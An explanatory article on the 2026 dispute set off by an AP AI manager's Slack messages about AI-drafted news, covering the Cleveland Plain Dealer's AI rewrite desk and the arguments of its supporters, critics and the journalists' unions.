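# The 2026 dispute at the Associated Press over AI-written news articles

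## What was said at the Associated Press, and what set it off

The Associated Press (AP) is an American news agency, or wire service, that sells reports, pictures and data to other news outlets. It is a not-for-profit cooperative serving its members, according to News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust*. In March 2026 the news site Semafor published messages from the agency's internal chat. In them, Aimee Rinehart, who managed AI products there, wrote that "resistance is futile" and that many editors would rather have an article from an AI than from a person. Colleagues objected angrily, and the AP said the exchange did not reflect its overall position on AI.

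The dispute is mostly about whether a person or software should write the article once a reporter has done the reporting. The software is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its developers train it on a vast quantity of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. When it is given a reporter's notes, a few quotes and an instruction to write 400 words of news, it writes the article one word or fragment at a time, based on that material and what it has already written. The training text includes many news articles, so the result usually looks like one, with the main fact at the top and the quotes in plausible places.

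The model's only information about the council meeting or the courtroom is what the reporter typed in. It produces likely next words without checking whether they are true, so a draft can contain a made-up quote, name or fact, known as a fabrication or hallucination. Newsrooms that use such drafts therefore rely on human review, in which a reporter or editor checks the draft before publication.

AI drafting means having a model write an article from a reporter's notes and quotes. It causes much more argument than AI-assisted articles, which a person writes using AI for tasks such as transcription, translation or headlines. Newsrooms do not always distinguish the two in their disclosure, the notice telling readers that AI had a part in an article. The Cleveland Plain Dealer, the Ohio newspaper where this story starts, labels its AI-drafted articles "produced with assistance from AI tools",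 according to The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (2026).

### The applicant who withdrew

Chris Quinn, who has led the Plain Dealer's newsroom since 2013, published a letter to readers on 14 February 2026 about a young person who had applied for a reporting fellowship and then withdrawn. The fellowship included no writing. The fellow would gather information and file notes to the paper's AI rewrite desk, where an editor has AI turn reporters' notes into drafts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the applicant as a current journalism student, while Kennedy's *An AI-boosting editor blasts j-schools as being out of touch* (2026) describes a recent graduate. The applicant stayed anonymous, and the reason for withdrawing is given in Quinn's words, which Convulsions' *AI Didn't Write This* quotes from the opening of the letter: "because of how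 we use artificial intelligence".

Quinn used the anecdote to argue for the desk and against journalism schools. In a passage that Kennedy reproduced, he wrote that reporters' jobs at the desk were "100 percent reporting". He said that taking the writing away had freed about a workday a week for each of them to spend on interviews and meeting sources. He accused journalism schools of teaching students to expect careers as magazine storytellers and to think of AI as something bad. "I don't blame the candidate. I blame the school," he wrote, in a line that the newsletter How Journalism Thinks criticized. He advised would-be journalists to skip the degree and study political science.

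The column spread quickly. Less than two years earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Quinn had gone viral with a column attacking Donald Trump, but this time much of the reaction came from other journalists and was hostile. Lionel Barber, a former editor of the *Financial Times*, called the idea "beyond dumb". Philip Lewis, an editor at HuffPost, quoted Quinn's phrase about "removing writing from reporters' workloads" and wrote that an editor who encouraged this should resign. Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) reports that the American Press Institute, which advises news organisations, credited Quinn for his openness but complained that he had not explained how AI improved the journalism.

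Quinn had defenders too. Jeff Jarvis, a well-known writer on journalism and technology, argued that he was right to look for ways to let reporters report more, provided that a responsible person oversaw the AI's output. Kennedy, who teaches journalism at Northeastern University, took a middle position. He said the column's description did not match his own school, which gives staff and students access to Claude. He could accept AI drafting stories about a house fire or a court hearing, but he wanted reporters to keep control of articles that draw on many interviews.

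### Rinehart's messages

AP employees discussed this argument on Slack, a workplace messaging program, sometime before 3 March. Rinehart was the agency's senior product manager for AI strategy. She did not work in the AP newsroom, according to TheWrap's *AP Manager Rankles Staff by Saying ‘Resistance’ to AI Is ‘Futile’*, a detail that Semafor's report does not include. She led projects across departments that brought generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other material) into news handling and other operations, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Aimee Rinehart*, a profile from her time in the job.

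However, the Page Center, a research centre at Penn State whose advisory board she joined, credited her with 30 years of experience in journalism, and she had been an editor on the print edition of the *Wall Street Journal Europe*. Before the strategy job she ran the AP's Local News AI initiative, which SXSW's *Aimee Rinehart* describes as an attempt to narrow the technology gap between national and local newsrooms. The plan was to score newsrooms on their readiness for AI, offer them free courses and advise them on using it. So she had probably talked to many local editors before she wrote about what they wanted.

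*It's bots vs. reporters at the AP* (Tani, 2026) made her messages public on the evening of 3 March. Max Tani, Semafor's media editor, did not say who had shared them with him. In the first message, Rinehart wrote that local newsrooms are "so strapped" that they are "turning for assistance on the news making process in every direction". Neither of the published replies disputed this, and the Plain Dealer fits the description. Quinn told The Washington Post that his newsroom had gone from some 400 employees in the late 1990s to 71.

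"Advance Publications got there first, others will follow," Rinehart then wrote, referring to the Plain Dealer's owner. "Resistance is futile." Her claim that Advance got there first is roughly right. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, told The Washington Post that the Plain Dealer was among the first mainstream newsrooms he knew of to automate writing systematically, although other outlets had published AI-generated prose before. "Resistance is futile" is the catchphrase of the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb other species into their collective. Rinehart may have meant it as a joke, though the published lines don't make that clear. Even as a joke, it was likely to upset people who were worried about their jobs.

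In the text Tani quoted, the phrase about resistance comes directly after a sentence about other companies doing what Advance had done, which follows one about hard-up local newsrooms. Read in that order, it is a forecast about local papers. It contains no instruction to anyone at the AP and no judgment about whether the outcome would be good. Tani opened his report by calling it a blunt message to the AP's staff about resistance to AI. AP journalists could still reasonably hear it as aimed at them, since they were reading it and its author ran AI projects at their employer.

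Rinehart made two different claims about editors' preferences. She wrote that some editors had told her they wanted reporters to stick to reporting and the articles to be "at least pre-written by AI", which describes a model writing the first draft and, presumably, a person finishing it. She also wrote that "many — and I mean MANY — editors" would rather have an article written by AI than one written by a person, which seems to be a judgment about the finished article. She gave no names and no number in the published messages, and it is unclear whether the editors worked at the AP, at its customers or at both. A year earlier, at the South by Southwest conference in March 2025, she had told the audience that many of the businesses the AP serves were specifying where they did not want generative AI, News Machines reported. Both remarks could be true, since "many" can describe both groups, but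 neither establishes much about what the typical customer wants.

Her last point was that reporting and writing are "two different skill sets" and that "rare — RARE — is the occasion when it's wrapped into one person". Few journalists would deny that the skills differ, and newspapers once employed rewrite staff to turn phoned-in notes into prose. Her claim that few people have both is much stronger. The AP pays a great many people to do both, and her remark to some of them that hardly anyone is good at both concerned their own work more directly than anything else in the published messages.

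Tani also paraphrased a suggestion from Rinehart that, in the future, reporters could go to events, collect quotes and have a large language model generate the story from them, saving time on stories they did not feel passionately about. Reporters would still write the pieces they cared about. TheWrap's summary left out this significant limit, reporting the suggestion as being that reporters could do their jobs more effectively if they let models write from their notes and quotes.

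Semafor published two anonymous replies from AP staff. A reporter called the attitude shown toward human writing "insulting and abhorrent". Another staffer said the people promoting these tools lived in "a totally different reality" from those who do the reporting.

The full thread has never been public, and later accounts rely on the excerpts Semafor selected. Columbia Journalism Review's *How Journalists Can Make AI Work for Them* (2026), which retold the episode on 12 March as a conversation that "turned ugly", used the same quotations. The number of participants is unknown, as is Rinehart's reply to her critics, if she made one. The angrier of the two replies to her referred to the disdain that "some of you have shown", so the writer evidently thought that more than one colleague had taken Rinehart's side, but nobody has published what those colleagues wrote. The American Press Institute's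 *Being ‘Team Human’ when talking about AI* placed the exchange in a Slack channel dedicated to AI and local news. If that is right, Rinehart was writing in a forum for the subject rather than addressing the whole staff.

### The AP's answer, and the commentary that took the remarks for policy

The AP told Semafor in a statement that the messages were an "internal discussion among staffers from different departments" and did not reflect "the overall position of the AP regarding the use of AI". It described itself as a leader in setting AI standards that protect the role of journalists while allowing AI for tasks such as translation, summaries, transcription and content tagging.

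The statement distanced the AP from the exchange without naming Rinehart or addressing her claims. Its list of AI uses did not include drafting, but the list began with "things like", so it did not rule anything out. The AP's written rules are the place to check what is ruled out. The AP gave TheWrap a longer version, which added that the agency's essential role was accurate, nonpartisan, eyewitness reporting and that "our journalists are as important as ever". The added sentences were warmer, but they praised reporting, which Rinehart had not proposed to take away from anyone. They did not mention writing, which was the subject of the objectors' complaint.

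The AP did not announce a policy of AI drafting in connection with the messages, but several commentators wrote as though it had. *With Journalism on Life Support the Associated Press Wants to Pull the Plug* (2026), published by the conservative site RedState two days after Semafor's report, presented Rinehart's messages as a declaration that AI drafting was the pathway for the company. Liberty Nation, also conservative, introduced her words as "the AP's take", although the Semafor report it was quoting included the AP's statement to the contrary.

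Critics of AI shared this reading. On 7 April, the blog Pivot to AI wrote that "out-loud contempt for journalists is now policy at AP", in a post that Pam (2026) reposted as *Associated Press dumps journalists for AI*. The day before, the AP had begun offering buyouts, which are payments to employees who agree to leave (Bauder and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation*). But the blog conceded that the agency's push into AI was "not yet about the news content", and predicted that it would be.

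On the published evidence, these commentators were wrong about policy, but they had some reason to take the remarks seriously, because the person in charge of AI projects at a news agency has more influence than most employees over which tools its journalists get. Her opinions are evidence of what one part of the AP was thinking in early 2026, though only weak evidence of what its editors had decided.

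### Rinehart since March

Rinehart has since left the AP. By August 2026 her profile at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where she is a media fellow, listed her as founder of an organisation called Frontier Collective and the AP as her most recent previous job, but gave no date or reason for the move. Nothing public connects her departure to the Slack messages. The venture was under way while she still worked at the AP. An earlier university profile, which listed her as working at the agency, already included a Frontier Collective email address and mentioned her plans for a language model made for journalism.

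The Frontier Collective wants to build a large language model that journalists control, using data that news organisations look after jointly. On its website, it accuses big technology companies of having scraped and profited from newsrooms' work, and says the tools now available to newsrooms "were created through copyright violation". The woman who wrote "resistance is futile" seems to think that the technology's arrival is settled but that its ownership is still worth fighting over.

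She has made no known public comment on the messages. The closest thing to one is her endorsement of Lewis, Zamith and Dodds's *Journalism in the Age of AI* (2026), which identifies her as a former AP manager. She wrote that AI has forced a reckoning over what matters most in journalism and "which parts belong to humans, machines, or some combination of both".

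## The case for having AI write the articles

Rinehart's published messages contain most of an argument for AI drafting, though not in order. Quinn has given the practical reasons. Two other people have made parts of the case to wider audiences: Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of Axel Springer, the German publisher that owns *Bild*, Politico and Business Insider, and Gina Chua, a former executive editor of Reuters who runs a journalism centre at the City University of New York. Put together, their remarks make this argument:

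1. Local newsrooms no longer have enough people to cover what they owe their communities.
2. Reporting is the scarce and valuable part of a journalist's work.
3. Few people are very good at both reporting and writing.
4. A language model can write a routine story adequately from a reporter's notes.
5. So reporters should spend with their sources the time they now spend typing.

### Too few people for the coverage

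Rinehart had been making the first point for years. In a September 2023 interview, Columbia Journalism Review's *The wireless telegraph changed journalism. AI will change it again*, she said that people in newsrooms, when asked where they need help, "will just gesture in all directions". That is close to what she wrote on Slack in 2026. She said local journalists were "shoveling coal", with neighbouring newsrooms closed, fewer colleagues and no time to experiment.

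Quinn presents AI writing as a way for newspapers to survive. In his February column, quoted in *How the AI tail is wagging the journalistic dog* (Brown, 2026), he wrote that his newsroom has far fewer reporters than in its best years but must "publish a lot of content" to sustain even its present size. Reporters therefore produce many more stories than they did in his day, and they also write the headlines and take the pictures. He told the Washington Post, in *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (Oremus and Nover, 2026), that other papers must follow his example to survive. A month earlier, the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, 130 miles away, had announced that it would close.

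The rewrite desk's stories come mostly from the suburbs in three counties around Cleveland, and Quinn says they restore some of the local coverage the paper lost when it shut most of its outlying bureaus more than a decade ago. So for him, the alternative to an AI-drafted story about Lorain County is no story. He was blunter about the paper's AI-generated videos. According to Poynter, he told an Axios reporter, "We're using AI because we don't have resources to do it any other way."

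That comparison is fair only where the paper could not have paid a person to write the story. If AI drafts replace articles that reporters were already writing, they have to be compared with those articles. The word "owe" in the first premise is easier to defend. According to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*, the newspaper chain McClatchy cut the job of the reporter who covered city hall and the schools in Tacoma, Washington, in September 2026. Few people would say that Tacoma can do without that coverage.

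Rinehart's remedy for the shortage used to be much more cautious than the one in her Slack messages. In 2023 she advised newsrooms to redesign their working methods first, then try simple automation, and turn to generative AI only after exhausting everything else. In Local Media Association's *Five questions with AP's Aimee Rinehart*, an early 2024 interview, she likened AI to an intern who takes over tedious tasks, a comparison she credited to Paris Brown of the *Baltimore Times*. She also cited a survey in which 56 percent of newsrooms saw content creation as the riskiest use of AI, and said this was why many were starting with behind-the-scenes work. One of her later examples, reported by News Machines, was a research tool that helped AP reporters find out what Kash Patel, then the nominee to run the FBI, had said on more than 100 podcasts.

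Some newsrooms had gone further by then and were using AI to draft stories. A 2024 AP survey that Rinehart co-wrote found that 70 percent of newsrooms used AI in some way, according to Cleveland Scene's summary. That figure also covers uses such as headlines, social media posts and transcription, so it doesn't show how many newsrooms were drafting articles with AI. Between these interviews and March 2026, Rinehart either came to think that AI could do the writing itself or became willing to say so.

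### What reporters are for

Döpfner has argued for the second premise since 2023. *The CEO of one of the world's biggest media companies just said* (Daniel, 2023) describes a letter to staff that year in which he wrote that AI could make independent journalism better than ever "or simply replace it". He expected software to gather breaking news faster than any person, and he told his journalists to concentrate on investigations, exclusives and original commentary. "Only those who create the best original content will survive," he wrote. In a CNN interview the same year, quoted in MediaPost's *Axel Springer Tells Staff They Only Have To Explain*, he listed the "boring stuff" that publishers could hand to AI: translation, technical production, some fact-checking and collecting information already in circulation. He saw the essence of the business as finding out things that somebody wanted hidden.

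In his early statements, Döpfner did not list writing among the boring stuff, and he listed commentary, which is mostly writing, among the things to keep. Those statements therefore support the idea that reporting is valuable, but not that writing is dispensable.

Speaking to journalists on fellowships at Harvard, in remarks published by Nieman Reports, Chua divided journalism into stages: asking questions, gathering facts, adding analysis and context, creating a narrative, distributing it and engaging with readers. She said journalists have put "almost all our soul and our identity" into the narrative, and that a machine now does narrative "better than most of us". She thinks their value lies in asking questions, gathering facts and building communities. In response to worries about jobs, she described a hypothetical meeting at which doctors reject a tool that would improve public health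 because it would put 80 percent of them out of work. Reporters covering the meeting, she said, would write that the doctors cared only about their jobs.

The analogy is a good answer to anyone who defends writing jobs for their own sake. But it holds only if the tool improves the result, and the AP's objectors deny that AI drafting does.

Chua also raised a copyright problem for her own side. Copyright protects wording but not facts, and she said it does not cover wording generated by AI. A newspaper that puts its effort into reporting and leaves the wording to a model could therefore own very little of what it publishes. Her answer is that newsrooms must build a close relationship with their readers, because a newsroom that only supplies information soon goes out of business. This matters for the second premise, since reporting can be extremely valuable to a town and still earn the newspaper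 nothing.

Rinehart has independent support for the third premise, that few people have both skills. Eleven days before her messages became public, Brown wrote in the *Church Times*, a British weekly, that dealing with people, digging out stories and arranging words are "distinct and very different skills" which very few journalists combine. He recalled that thirty or forty years ago only a lucky reporter saw his own sentences in print, because editors treated copy as raw material. In *Should journalists use AI for writing?*, Simon points to the same history of rewrite desks and calls the notion that journalists report and write their own stories "fairly modern".

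That history is evidence that a newsroom can split the job in two. It is weaker evidence that software can do the second half, because the old rewriters were journalists who could notice a hole in the story and ask the reporter about it. Brown also wrote that few journalists combine the skills when they need only one or two of them to succeed, but Rinehart left out that condition. If Brown is right, the shortage may come partly from what newspapers reward.

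Rinehart's argument hardly depends on the remark that insulted her colleagues' abilities. A routine story calls for competent writing, which is much more common than excellent writing, and a newsroom full of people who could do both jobs well might still save time by having a model produce the first draft.

### Routine stories and the time they take

Chua told Columbia Journalism Review in February 2026 that AI is a better editor than writer but can plausibly write simple stories. "No, it's not going to win any prizes," she said, but it would convey the information reasonably efficiently, and better still if a person looked at it first. Stephen Adler directs a journalism ethics programme at New York University that received seed money from OpenAI. In a March essay for the same magazine, he said he thinks AI can draft a sports recap or a corporate earnings report faster than he can and, for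 the audience, about as well. He would never use it to draft features, analysis or investigations.

This works only if someone knows which stories are routine before anyone writes them. A council vote on a land sale looks routine until a reporter notices who owns the land. Quinn admits he doesn't yet know where the boundary is, and told Oremus and Nover that finding it was part of the experiment. Checking a draft must also take less time than writing one, and a reporter who has to compare every line with her notes may not save much time.

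Nick Diakopoulos, who studies AI and journalism at Northwestern University, told the same reporters that current tools struggle to judge whether a source is credible, what matters to a particular community and what the main point of a story should be. Under Quinn's arrangement, people are supposed to make those decisions. Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County for the paper, said she still outlines the story and decides "what the news is and what the tone should be". This reasonably answers his concern, but a reporter who has chosen the main point, the order and the tone has already done a good part of the writing.

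Tani, who called drafting one of the least useful applications of AI for now, wrote of "helping" a few proud writers "save a few minutes on their copy". Quinn put the saving at a workday a week. Quinn's paper expects its county reporters to file four stories a day, or twenty in a five-day week, so eight hours saved works out to 24 minutes a story, which is closer to Tani's estimate than the weekly total suggests. Saving even a few minutes per story adds up for a reporter filing short items at that rate, but one who writes a single long article a week would gain much less.

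The fifth step also assumes that publishers will spend the saved time on reporting. Simon doubts that they usually will. He invokes the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it, because efficiency made coal-powered work cheaper. If a news story becomes cheaper to produce, he argues, publishers will be tempted to produce more stories and spend nothing extra on reporting. Something like this had already happened in Cleveland, where the rewrite desk is partly a remedy for a problem that earlier AI tools caused. Those tools left the newsroom with more stories than it expected, and reporters spent more time typing than ever, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

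Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at the business magazine *Fortune*, has produced hundreds of stories with AI. He told Simon and Adami, in *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*, that nine months of working this way had pushed him into more original reporting, because AI can only draw on what already exists and readers want more than that. Simon and Adami brought up their own survey of British journalists, in which those who used AI more often were also more likely to feel that they spent too much time on low-level tasks. That finding doesn't support the promise that AI reduces drudgery, but it doesn't refute Lichtenberg either, since the people with the most drudgery may be the first to turn to AI.

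Some outlets have no reporters whose time AI could free. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*, published on 3 December 2026, describes Daily News, a company that lets anyone start a local publication and fill it with AI-generated articles based on public meetings and government documents. Of its 45 publications, 11 had no local editor. Its founder, Paul Allen, who also co-founded the genealogy site Ancestry.com, presents it as a way to replace lost newspapers. The first premise gives him some support, since a town with no newspaper may well be better off with a summary of its council meeting than with nothing. But the rest of the argument doesn't support him, because it justifies automated writing on the grounds that people will spend the time saved on reporting.

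### Useful, better or unavoidable

Supporters of AI drafting tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The most modest claim is that AI drafting is useful. Quinn, Chua and Adler all say it is, within limits, and the five-step argument supports only this claim.

Another argument is that AI copy is better than most of what people write. Chua's remark about narrative comes close to this, although she was speaking of journalism in general and made a much smaller claim when asked about news stories. Rinehart claims that many editors would prefer AI-written articles, but an editor can prefer a draft because it arrives early and at the right length. Quinn hasn't said that the desk's prose is better than his reporters', and his argument doesn't depend on it.

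Rinehart and Döpfner say most plainly that the change is unavoidable. Döpfner's warnings have become sharper since 2023. At a company-wide meeting in July 2025, first reported by Darcy (2025) in *Axel Springer’s A.I. Edict*, he called AI the biggest change in modern civilisation. He said employees need not justify using it: "You only have to explain if you didn't". According to TheWrap's *CEO of Europe’s Largest Publisher Mandates AI Use in Newsrooms*, they would be responsible for double- and triple-checking the results, but articles would carry no notice that AI had helped. Tani reported that in early 2026 Döpfner repeatedly told staff at Politico and Business Insider that news organisations that did not embrace AI would almost certainly fail.

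These warnings concern AI in general, including its use for presentations and analysing documents. A publisher could heed them all and still have people write every article. Rinehart's forecast was specifically about local newsrooms following the Plain Dealer, so Döpfner's authority supports it less than it might seem to.

Both forecasts rest on an argument about competition. If one newspaper can fill its website cheaply, a rival that pays people to write the same kind of story will struggle to keep up. But this is true only if the cheap stories bring in money. Döpfner's prediction that only the best original content will survive suggests that they may not, because once every publisher can produce routine articles for almost nothing, hardly anyone will be able to charge for them. Even if the forecasts are correct, that is not a reason to welcome the change. One AP reporter who objected angrily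 to her messages also wrote that "AI may be inevitable".

### Is it only about cutting costs?

The argument is partly about money, and its first premise is about the lack of it, but a publisher who followed the argument would spend the savings on reporting. Quinn told Columbia Journalism Review that he aims neither to reduce the number of journalists nor to increase output. To start the desk, he had to add a post, advertised as *AI Rewrite Specialist* at $65,000 to $70,000 a year. He says that AI is already improving the paper's finances and helping it keep staff. He is especially pleased with a tool that turns reporters' podcasts into articles, which he credits with more than 10 million page views in 2025.

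Quinn presents transcription, proofreading and copy-editing as chores that AI can take off reporters' hands. But one of his own staff, who called these tasks "busy work", told Oremus and Nover that they "used to be someone else's job". A newspaper that gives this work to AI can therefore employ fewer people even if it keeps every reporter.

The objection has more force elsewhere. In 2023 *Bild* planned to cut several hundred jobs, and its owner, Axel Springer, told staff that it would part with colleagues whose tasks were now performed by AI or other automated processes (Fortune, 2023). In October 2026 the *Telegraph*, which Axel Springer had bought in June, announced up to 100 job cuts while describing its ambition to become a "global, AI-powered" business (Brooker, 2026). The *Telegraph* told staff that it needed a simpler organisation and faster decisions, not that AI would do their work.

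McClatchy is the clearest case. When it laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026, an executive wrote to staff that the company would invest in journalism that was "differentiated, consequential and difficult to replicate", which restates the second premise. Mills Rodrigo found that the same round of layoffs cut 10 of the 18 reporters at the *Idaho Statesman*. Editor and Publisher's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* reports that in November executives told employees that the chain's local journalism was no longer a viable business model and that the chain had to rebuild around AI to survive. The plans included lifestyle websites with AI-generated articles. The argument for AI drafting cannot justify those cuts, because if reporting is the scarce and valuable part of the work, a newspaper should lay off reporters last.

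## The case of the journalists who objected

Tani published replies from two AP employees. The first, a reporter, wrote that strong reporting and clear writing were "the lifeblood of journalism, not AI-written slop" (slop is the usual insult for careless machine-made text). The reporter conceded that AI might be inevitable, but called it "disgraceful" to denigrate colleagues who write for a living, "without whom there would be no AP". The second employee complained that AI's promoters were out of touch with daily reporting.

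Given that concession, the first reporter can't have been angry mainly about Rinehart's forecast. The complaint was about how Rinehart and others had spoken of their colleagues' work, and it would stand even if Rinehart were right about every local newsroom in the country. The reporter also asserted that clear writing matters as much as reporting, but gave no reason. Others gave reasons that winter, mostly while criticising Quinn's column.

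It is unclear how many AP journalists agreed with the two, but worry about AI is common among journalists. Press Gazette reported on a Reuters Institute study in which 62 percent of UK journalists saw AI as a large or very large threat to journalism.

### Writing as part of the reporting

The best-known attacks on Quinn contain little reasoning. Lionel Barber gave no reasons for his, and Philip Lewis objected that Quinn treated writing as a burden. Sam Allard, an Axios reporter in Cleveland whom Oremus and Nover quoted, sided with the applicant, whom he described as hoping to do journalism rather than become "an AI content farmer". Lewis and Allard both assumed that writing is part of a journalist's job, which Quinn disputes.

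Kennedy objected because the part of his work he enjoys most is writing, which lets him make sense of what he has gathered, and because he thinks he is better than AI at choosing what to include, leave out and emphasise. An article from Middle Tennessee State University similarly complained that Quinn's system takes away the reporter's judgment about how to tell a story. The newsletter How Journalism Thinks called writing "thinking made visible" and the place where a reporter "confronts the limits of their knowledge".

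A reader commenting on Kennedy's post put the argument most exactly. If the fifteenth paragraph won't work, the commenter wrote, the problem is probably in the tenth. If the writing won't work, the problem is probably in the reporting, and if the reporting won't work, the problem is in the idea for the story. Suppose a reporter is writing about a town's decision to close its swimming pool. When she gets to the cost of repairs, she realizes she doesn't know whether the mayor's figure was for one year or ten, so she calls the town hall. A language model with the same notes can write a smooth sentence that repeats the figure without saying what period it covers, so the reporter never gets stuck and doesn't call.

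*Convulsions*, whose author became a journalist in 1985, says that AI has robbed reporters of "at least half the job". The best reply is that long before AI, newspapers had rewrite men to write up what reporters phoned in from a fire or a courthouse. Some of those reporters, known as legmen, hardly wrote at all, but they were still considered journalists. Quinn modelled his desk on this system.

But a rewrite man who couldn't finish a sentence could ask the reporter on the other end of the line, so someone still did the thinking that the commenter described, even if it wasn't the reporter. The old desk also existed largely because the telephone was the fastest way to get news from the street into print. A reporter who can type a story on a laptop and send it from the courthouse steps doesn't need to phone it in. Kennedy also doubts that the rewrite man handled nuance as well as the reporter.

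In Cleveland, a person still works between the reporter and the model. Joshua Newman, who used to cover the University of Texas for a website in Austin, prompts the model, checks its draft and sends it back to the reporter. Either of them may notice that the repair figure is missing the time period it covers, so the craft argument doesn't prove that gaps will get into print. But catching them now depends on two people closely reading text that looks finished, whereas a writer runs into many of them even when she isn't being careful.

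Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, argues instead that reporters understand more when they spend less time at a screen. She told Columbia Journalism Review that the desk had given Hannah Drown time to sit at kitchen tables in rural Lorain County, where the state had been quietly assembling farmland for industry, and listen to families explain what the land meant to them. This partly answers the American Press Institute's complaint that Quinn never explained how AI improved the journalism. An afternoon in those kitchens probably taught Drown more than an afternoon of drafting would have. But Quinn also says that people still do most of the writing on the paper's more in-depth stories, so in practice he accepts part of the craft argument.

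### How beginners learn

The dispute was set off by a fellowship, the kind of job in which young reporters have usually learned to write. Kennedy and his colleagues generally forbid students to have AI write for them, because teaching writing is one of a journalism school's main purposes. A Plain Dealer employee worried that younger colleagues were losing the same training at work. One reader of Convulsions pointed out that Hemingway and Steinbeck had backgrounds in journalism, and asked how anyone could now learn to write good prose without paying $50,000 for a master's degree.

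Some students may be giving up the practice of writing before any employer asks them to. A'lauren Gilchrist, the student representative on the board of the National Association of Black Journalists, said in The Objective's *It's healthy for student journalists to raise concerns about AI* that many students were losing the motivation to find and write their own stories. A writer at the student newspaper she edits had handed in a draft generated entirely by ChatGPT. This is one editor's impression of students who chose to use AI, whereas the Cleveland fellow would have had no choice.

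Quinn replies that schools handicap students by teaching them that AI is bad. The same article partly supports him. Its writer, Emma Bainbridge, who is early in her career, finds that employers ask for knowledge of AI tools in most of the reporting jobs she looks at. But a student can learn to use those tools and still learn to write, and Kennedy's school seems to be trying to teach both.

Quinn has also suggested staffing the rewrite desk with reporters straight out of college, so that they could learn what makes a good story. Comparing draft after draft with reporters' notes would show them many good and bad openings and teach them where models go wrong. But editors normally judge other people's copy after years of producing their own. Atassi joined the newsroom as an intern two decades ago and has covered subjects from courts to COVID. A new graduate would have to spot a weak story without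 that experience. And because one rewriter can serve several reporters, most beginners would be sending in notes rather than working at the desk.

The comparison with old newsrooms gives Quinn's argument little support. The *Church Times* columnist remembered reporters whose sentences rarely survived editing, but those reporters had written their own drafts and could compare them with the printed version the next morning. A fellow in Cleveland could study the draft the model made from her notes, and might learn something from it, but she would not have tried to write the story herself first. Newman started working on stories with AI in January 2026, so it is much too early to know what sort of reporters this system produces.

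### Respect and distance

After Semafor's report, the American Press Institute wrote that talk of downgrading writing can make reporters feel that managers see them as "mere stenographers". It urged newsroom leaders to speak about AI with "a heavy dose of respect" for journalists' work. It had already criticized Quinn for basing his case against journalism schools on anecdote and "unsupported generalizations". Bainbridge thought that newsrooms hoping to win readers' trust should encourage students to think critically about AI, and that Quinn had disparaged a student for doing so.

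One reply is that hurt feelings are not evidence about the quality of AI drafts. If few people both report and write well, a news agency's managers need to be able to discuss it, even if the discussion stings. But Rinehart's proposal didn't need that claim, and making it had a practical drawback. AI drafting depends on reporters to check the drafts, and reporters who have just heard that reporters can seldom write have little reason to check them with enthusiasm.

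The second AP employee complained that Rinehart, who worked outside the newsroom, would not have had to file the stories she was describing. Rinehart's defenders can point to her time as a night editor and web producer at the *New York Times* in the late 1990s, and to Drown, who reports every day and likes the rewrite desk. Journalists, for their part, have an obvious interest in concluding that writing can't be automated, since they write for a living.

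Rinehart had also once made the objectors' case herself. In an undated interview with the Page Center, probably from about 2024, she said about using generative AI in news, "the more I work with it, the less I think it's appropriate". She had tested it on a story about Israel selling arms to Germany for the first time. The AI "made it sound like a used car salesman", she said, when there was "too much history packed into that concept". She may not have contradicted herself, because models have improved enormously since then and in 2026 she was talking about stories that reporters don't care much about. Even so, her earlier remarks strongly supported her critics on Slack.

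The strongest part of the complaint about distance concerns who takes the blame. In the week Semafor published the messages, the technology site Ars Technica fired a reporter who had inadvertently published fabricated quotes while using AI, according to TheWrap. At the Plain Dealer, an AI-drafted story carries only the reporter's byline unless the reporter did very little, such as forwarding a press release. The byline does not include the manager who chose the tool. The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026) describes union members at two newspapers elsewhere in Ohio who demanded in October that their employer take their names off stories because of an AI tool.

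### Human authorship as something to sell

When the AP offered buyouts in April, a month after the Slack messages, the News Media Guild, the union that represents AP journalists in the United States, accused it of ignoring an opportunity to market its stories as "ones that are and always will be created by human journalists", Bauder and Lichtenberg reported. The AP told a conservative news site in Maine that the staff changes had nothing to do with AI, according to Cohen (2026), in *Associated Press Staffers Fight ‘AI Transition’ Plans*. The union's argument is commercial, and requires only that some customers will pay more, or stay longer, for human work. It doesn't depend on whether AI was behind the staff changes or whether people write better than models.

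The same statement accused the AP of refusing to give its journalists "appropriate training and tools", and the union had asked to bargain over AI the week before, so it was not rejecting technology altogether. But it was less resigned than the reporter on Slack. In the longer text printed in People's World's *AI used against Associated Press and ProPublica journalists*, the union described the AP as "flailing and desperate, chasing trends that will soon disappear". Cohen took this to refer partly to AI. If so, the objectors disagreed about the future, and the union's forecast looks much weaker than the reporter's.

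The AP's executive editor, Julie Pace, holds a version of the union's view. In an interview about the buyouts, she said that being able to associate "a real person" with a story "builds more credibility". But she was talking about journalists appearing in public to explain how they got their stories, which a reporter could also do for a story that a model had drafted.

Others have since taken up the idea. The Lenfest Institute's *AI isn’t a journalist* (2026) asks whether AI's limitations give newsrooms a chance to stress the humanity of their work and increase revenue. The institute does not oppose AI, since it runs an AI fellowship programme with OpenAI's support. In November, Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the national union of US news workers, told the magazine *Fast Company* that news outlets should focus on people telling stories and not "lean into the very unpopular thing"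 (Tameez, 2026, *How the U.S.’s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught*).

Schleuss is right that the public is wary. Lewis and colleagues cite a Reuters Institute survey of 12,000 people in six countries, in which 62 percent were comfortable with news made entirely by journalists and 12 percent with news made entirely by AI. Only 21 percent were comfortable with news made by AI with human oversight. But people who say they are comfortable with a kind of news may not pay for it.

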